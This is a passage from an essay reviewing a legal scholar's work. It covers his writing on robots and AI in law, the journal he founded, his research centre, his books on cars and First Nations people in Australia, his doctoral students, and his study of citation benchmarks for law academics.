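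Goding and Tranter then look for the same pattern in legal scholarship. Articles often open with robots conquering or infiltrating the human world. Ryan Calo, a leading American scholar of robot law, defines robots in the fullest sense as physical objects. Writers who accept that robots take many forms still use cars and drones as examples. Others write of a robot's "human or corporate masters".

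Goding and Tranter argue that this picture misses how digital systems work. An automated car has a body, but it also sends data elsewhere, and software trained on that data changes how the car behaves. People are also less separate from machines than the picture suggests. A food delivery rider works as a combination of person, bicycle, phone and platform, and in a partly automated car the human and the system share the driving. Goding and Tranter do not believe the network is all-knowing, and they compare it to a "Weird Uncle" rather than Big Brother. Data lose their context when collected, so a company's picture of a person is often wrong. They also object that the "human" whom lawyers want to protect has usually been a privileged white man.

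They argue that legal scholars should find out how digital systems already order people's lives and who gains power from it, and should also imagine better futures, with help from feminist and non-Western science fiction.

The parallels between the stories and the scholarship are convincing, but it is less clear that the stories caused them. Goding and Tranter chose legal writing that is explicitly about robots, which one would expect to discuss physical machines. They also cite exceptions, including a scholar who counts the tax program TurboTax as a robot. Lawyers also have a practical reason to separate humans from machines. In the case of the blocked intersection, a court has to distinguish what the driver did from what the car did before it can hold anyone responsible. Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, whom Goding and Tranter quote, argue that the blurring of humans and robots makes a clear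 legal line more necessary. One could accept that driving is now shared and still divide the duties, with the human answerable for ignoring a warning and the company for what the system does in the meantime.

### Two stories about AI

In July 2026 Tranter and Matilda Arvidsson, of Lund University in Sweden, extended the argument to AI in *Ordering of Human-Artificial Intelligent Constructs*, an essay introducing a group of articles in a law journal. Arvidsson and Tranter (2026) describe two dominant imaginaries of AI. One is a story of plenty, in which AI makes people richer as long as the law protects intellectual property, contracts and companies. The other is a story of harm, in which AI endangers people and the state has to assess risks, issue licences and supervise. Their main example of the second is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. They regard the dispute between the two as an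 old one about capitalism, and think both sides mistakenly treat AI as a thing separate from the people and laws around it.

This is a little unfair to the AI Act, which also places duties on the companies that supply and use AI and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The description does fit some of Tranter's own work, such as his 2024 submission with Brady, which opens with the "undeniable benefits" of automated transport and then supports a national regulator to manage the risks.

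Arvidsson and Tranter also remark that claims about AI's future rest "not necessarily on hard evidence of AI disruption" but on very old stories about artificial life. They cite the 2023 robot article in support, but it compared stories with legal writing and didn't test any forecast about AI. The remark is too sweeping for claims about what AI will be able to do. Researchers regularly give AI models set tasks and record how many they complete, so forecasts of more capable AI can rest on the trend in those results instead of on old stories.

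The remark is more convincing when applied to claims about society. AI's effect on employment, for example, is hard to measure because interest rates, trade and companies' plans change at the same time. People who are certain about the effect may be going beyond the evidence and relying on stories.

Arvidsson and Tranter offer two alternatives to the dominant stories. In one, AI is becoming a kind of law. Modern law developed around writing, printing and paper files, and software now does some of what they did. A program that calculates a welfare payment, for example, applies a rule without an official reading it. The important question is then which values people should build into such programs. Arvidsson and Tranter complain that legal scholars have left this to designers, whose talk of fairness and transparency they find thin. This is a good challenge to their own profession, but they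 don't say which values they would choose.

The other alternative returns to Donna Haraway's cyborg, the idea that people and machines shape each other, so lawyers should study the combinations. Two of the articles they introduce make this abstract idea more concrete. Joaquín Santuber, Mariana Costa Morais and Kristina Tica built an art installation about the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. Visitors sit among screens and big red buttons while software labels people in video images as threats, and the experience is tiring and isolating. The installation raises a fair doubt about whether someone with a button is really in control.

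Chris Dent contributed a short story in which an AI assesses the memories of a dead man. The AI recalculates the probabilities after every exchange, so there is no single moment at which it decides. Dent contrasts this with a legal decision, which a human makes at a particular time. The difference would matter in administrative law, one of the subjects Tranter has taught, because people who challenge a government decision usually have to identify the decision and act within a fixed time after it.

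## What has he built with others: journals, a research centre, projects and students?

Tranter and Arvidsson published their AI essay in *Law, Technology and Humans*, a journal that Tranter founded at QUT in 2019 and still edits. Before that, according to an earlier QUT profile, he was managing editor of the *Griffith Law Review* from 2007 to 2011, and in 2016 he became an associate editor of the *International Journal for the Semiotics of Law*, which covers law's use of signs and symbols.

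### A journal with a complaint

The first issue came out in November 2019. In the opening editorial, *Welcome to the Multiverse*, Tranter (2019) again criticised lawyers who look for the gaps a new technology will open in the law. He complained that they seldom say what the law should achieve, and leave that to "policymakers" or an undefined "we". He wanted a journal with a wider range of stories and methods. He didn't list values in the editorial either, so it works better as a call for variety than as an answer to his complaint.

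He explained the idea through the journal's banner, a photograph of graffiti on a brick wall. The graffiti shows a woman of colour watching, with a finger on her chin. Tranter compared it with the usual picture for technology law, a face made of glowing pixels in a black void. He pointed out that bricks and spray paint are technologies too, although people have stopped noticing them. The graffiti also raises legal questions, since it could be a trespass or a work that heritage law protects.

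Some papers in the first issue fit this programme well. Stebin Sam and Ashley Pearson found that community legal centres in Queensland chose technology sensibly, according to what clients needed and what the centres could afford. Margaret Thornton studied people working in "NewLaw", a label for newer kinds of legal business that often rely on flexible or short-term work.

The journal is free to read, and its Creative Commons licence lets people reuse the articles if they credit the authors. Law, Technology and Humans' *New Issue* (2026) describes it as a "Diamond" journal, meaning that it is open access and doesn't charge authors either. QUT's law school and research centre support it. Most of Tranter's books, by contrast, have come out with commercial publishers.

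The July 2026 issue of Law, Technology and Humans has authors from eight countries. Besides the articles on human oversight and the dead man's memories, the AI symposium includes articles by David Tilt on how patent law defines an inventor and Kaif Siddiqui on *Psycho-Pass*, a Japanese animated series about a society that uses a computer system to judge who is likely to commit crimes. The issue also has general articles on the right to repair, HIV data in sub-Saharan Africa and consent to AI health services. In another, Jing Qian asks whether the law of negligence could regulate a harmful algorithmic system. This is close to the gap-filling Tranter criticised in 2019, but including it probably makes the journal more useful, because people harmed by such a system need to know whether they can sue.

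### The research centre

QUT publicised the journal in June 2019 at the launch of its Law Lab, a group of researchers from across the law faculty. Belinda Bennett, who later wrote with Tranter on automated vehicles, directed the lab. QUT said the lab's five themes included robotics and AI, digital justice and health care.

Tranter directs QUT's Human Technology Law Centre (also spelled "Humans Technology Law Centre") and leads its stream on computational law. The other two streams deal with automation and with how law treats humans and nonhumans. The centre's stated aim is to "inspire and build better technological futures", for the planet as well as for people. It was running by 2023, when QUT announced that it would host that year's conference of the Law, Literature and Humanities Association of Australasia. It works on many of the same topics as the Law Lab and may have grown out of it.

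The Human Technology Law Centre lists Lyria Bennett Moses, who had asked Tranter for the "so what" of his Frankenstein argument in 2007, on its advisory board, along with Michael Milford, a co-director of QUT's robotics centre. The centre runs seminars, trains researchers and supports the journal. It is hard to tell how much it has added to QUT's research, because its members would presumably have written many of the same articles without it.

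### First Nations people and the car

Tranter's most substantial collaboration outside automated vehicles is about the harm ordinary cars have done to First Nations people. Masterton, his co-author on the driver licence article, cites government data for four states and the Northern Territory, where First Nations people are about 2.8 times as likely as other Australians to die on the road. In those places, 791 First Nations people died on the road between 2012 and 2021.

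Tranter was one of five authors who asked why decades of road safety research had done so little about this. Johansen, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Decolonizing road safety for transportation justice in Australia*, argued that the research has to involve First Nations people and use methods suited to their cultures. They assessed several such methods and thought yarning, in which people pass on and exchange knowledge through conversation and stories, was promising.

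This finding is about how to do research, and it leaves open whether yarning would prevent deaths. It might well help, because a researcher who hears how people in a remote community travel could learn why they drive without a licence or crowd into one car, which crash statistics don't explain. To test this, researchers could design a safety programme from such conversations and count injuries before and after it, ideally comparing the results with those from similar communities.

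The larger work is *Unsettling Colonial Automobilities* (2023), a book Tranter wrote with the lawyer and criminologist Thalia Anthony, the Wiradjuri health researcher Juanita Sherwood and the criminologist Harry Blagg. The book examines what part the motor vehicle has played in Australian colonialism and how First Nations people have used it for their own ends. Tranter came to the subject through the 1997 national report on the Stolen Generations, the First Nations children governments took from their families. He noticed that most survivors remembered the vehicle that took them away.

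Anthony and Blagg came to the subject through the Northern Territory Intervention. In 2007 the federal government sent police, soldiers and welfare officers into First Nations communities, giving the protection of children as its reason. For *STOP in the Name of Who’s Law?*, they studied two communities in central Australia between 2006 and 2010 and found a dramatic increase in the criminalisation of driving offences. Tranter had no part in their project on the Intervention, which the Australian Institute of Criminology funded.

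For the book, the four combined that research with colonial history, court decisions, films and paintings. They begin with massacres, missions and the trucks that carried children away, then turn to present-day driving law. Police in the Northern Territory often charge people with driving unlicensed, unregistered and uninsured together. These rules apply to everyone but are much harder to follow in remote places with bad roads and few registry services. One chapter builds on a 2018 article in which Anthony and Tranter examined judges' reasons for the sentences they gave Indigenous drivers. The two argued that the state was using mundane regulation to break up Indigenous communities and assimilate their members.

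The book's main new term is "necroautomobility", roughly the use of vehicles in ways that kill. Anthony and colleagues apply it to police chases and to private drivers. One of their main cases is the death of Elijah Doherty, a 14-year-old, in Kalgoorlie, Western Australia, in 2016. A man in a utility truck had chased him, believing Doherty was riding a stolen motorbike. A jury acquitted the driver of manslaughter, and he received three years in prison for dangerous driving causing death. The four authors argue that the court played down the danger and the harm, and discuss racial disparities in sentences for dangerous driving.

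The last chapter is about First Nations people's own uses of cars. Its main example is night patrols, in which local people, often women, drive around a community to keep others safe. Patrol workers also have to deal with the performance targets attached to government funding, which don't always match what the community wants from the patrols. Another example is *Bush Mechanics*, a television series in which Warlpiri men keep old cars running with whatever they can find.

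Young (2026) called the book "compelling" in *Automobiles, Cultures and the Question of Law*. Its account of the Intervention is persuasive because it compares before and after, though two communities are a small sample and some of the increase may be due to new police noticing offences that had gone unpunished. The claim about sentencing needs more evidence, because a few dangerous driving cases will differ in speed, plea and criminal record. A larger set of similar cases would be needed to show how much race mattered.

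The book is also in tension with the road safety figures. If police stopped enforcing the rules on licences and roadworthy cars, fewer First Nations people would go to court, but more might die in crashes. Help with getting a licence, which Tranter and Masterton recommended in their 2023 article, avoids this problem because it would reduce offences without removing the rule. Better roads would also improve safety without prosecutions.

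### Edited books and doctoral students

Much of Tranter's other joint work consists of edited books. He edited a collection on law and justice in Japanese popular culture with Ashley Pearson and Thomas Giddens in 2018, and another on law in Australian film and television with Kim Weinert and Karen Crawley in 2020. *Carl Schmitt and The Buribunks* (2022), with Edwin Bikundo, is about Schmitt's 1918 satire on the Buribunks, people who write down every moment of their lives in diaries.

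The two science fiction volumes he edited with Alex Green and Mitchell Travis are dated 2025. He contributed a chapter to one of them on *Star Trek*, which depicts a much more orderly future than *Dune* or *Mad Max*. He and Arvidsson are also editing a handbook on AI, due in 2027.

One of Tranter's doctoral students completed a thesis in 2021 on whether Australian law could adapt to the harm that automated vehicles might cause. In 2024, another wrote about regulating commercial ships that can be operated remotely or operate by themselves, and Tranter wrote an article with Horne, Humphries and Guilfoyle on Australian maritime law and autonomous vessels. Ships are a useful extension of the work on cars because much of maritime law was written for vessels with a master and crew on board, just as road law was written for vehicles with a driver.

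A 2023 thesis examined what shapes the use of workplace wearables, devices that workers wear and that can collect data about them. This is closer to the study of everyday technology that Tranter has called for than to another search for gaps in the law. Earlier students wrote on rock music, lawyers in Hong Kong television dramas and legal personhood in video games. According to QUT, his current students' topics include large language models and ideology, superhero comics, and consumer law for automated vehicles in Australia and China.

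Griffith gave him a research supervision award in 2017, and QUT's law school has since given him several more. The text of his profile dates the QUT awards to 2021, 2023 and 2024, but its list of awards dates them to 2021 and 2025.

### Counting citations

Tranter's study of academic careers began at a seminar on how to win a grant from the Australian Research Council. A speaker told more than 100 mostly junior academics to compare their citation figures with the benchmarks for their discipline, but law had no recent Australian benchmarks. Tranter and Peters (2025) set out to provide them in *Benchmarks for Australian Law Researchers’ H-Index and Citation Count Bibliometrics*, although both dislike judging scholars this way.

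They used the websites of Australian law schools to list 1,441 academics, leaving out casual, visiting and retired staff and people in mainly teaching jobs. In September 2024 a research assistant looked up each name on Google Scholar and recorded the figures for the 913 with a public profile. These included total citations and the h-index, which is the largest number *h* for which a person has *h* publications with at least *h* citations each. For example, someone with an h-index of 10 has ten publications cited at least ten times each.

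The table gives the medians that Tranter and Peters found. The last column is calculated from their counts of people with and without profiles.

| Rank | Academics with a profile | Median citations | Median h-index | Share with a profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Associate lecturer | 8 | 9 | 1 | 26% |
| Lecturer | 188 | 60.5 | 4 | 45% |
| Senior lecturer | 233 | 119 | 5 | 67% |
| Associate professor | 209 | 302 | 9 | 76% |
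| Professor | 271 | 799.5 | 14 | 74% |

Tranter and Peters recommend the median because a few heavily cited people pull up the mean. Professors' mean of 1,358 citations, for example, is far above their median. A senior lecturer seeking promotion could use the table to show that an h-index of 10 is above the median for associate professors.

The last column shows that more than half of lecturers have no profile. People with few citations have less reason to create one, so the true median for lecturers may be lower than 60.5, and a junior academic below that benchmark may still be typical. Bond University's *How to maximise your citations* gives similar averages for 387 academics in three states, with a mean h-index of 9.3 against 9.5 in the national study. But it also relied on Google Scholar profiles, so it can't correct for the missing academics.

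Tranter and Peters acknowledge other limits. Google Scholar counts self-citations and sometimes credits people with publications that aren't theirs. The study doesn't separate fields of law or allow for people who have had years free of teaching. Citation counts also depend heavily on the database. Web of Science listed 2,669 citations for H. L. A. Hart in November 2024, while Google Scholar showed 26,564 for *The Concept of Law* alone.

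The article appeared in Tranter's own journal. Tranter and Peters state that others handled the review independently, and they have made the raw data available to download, so readers can check the figures.

They end by proposing, half as a joke, a "T-P index", the number of peer reviews a person has done divided by their number of publications. It would reward people who read and comment on colleagues' work, which citation counts don't measure. But because the index is a ratio, someone with one article and ten reviews would score 10, while someone with 50 articles and 200 reviews would score only 4, despite having done twenty times as much reviewing.
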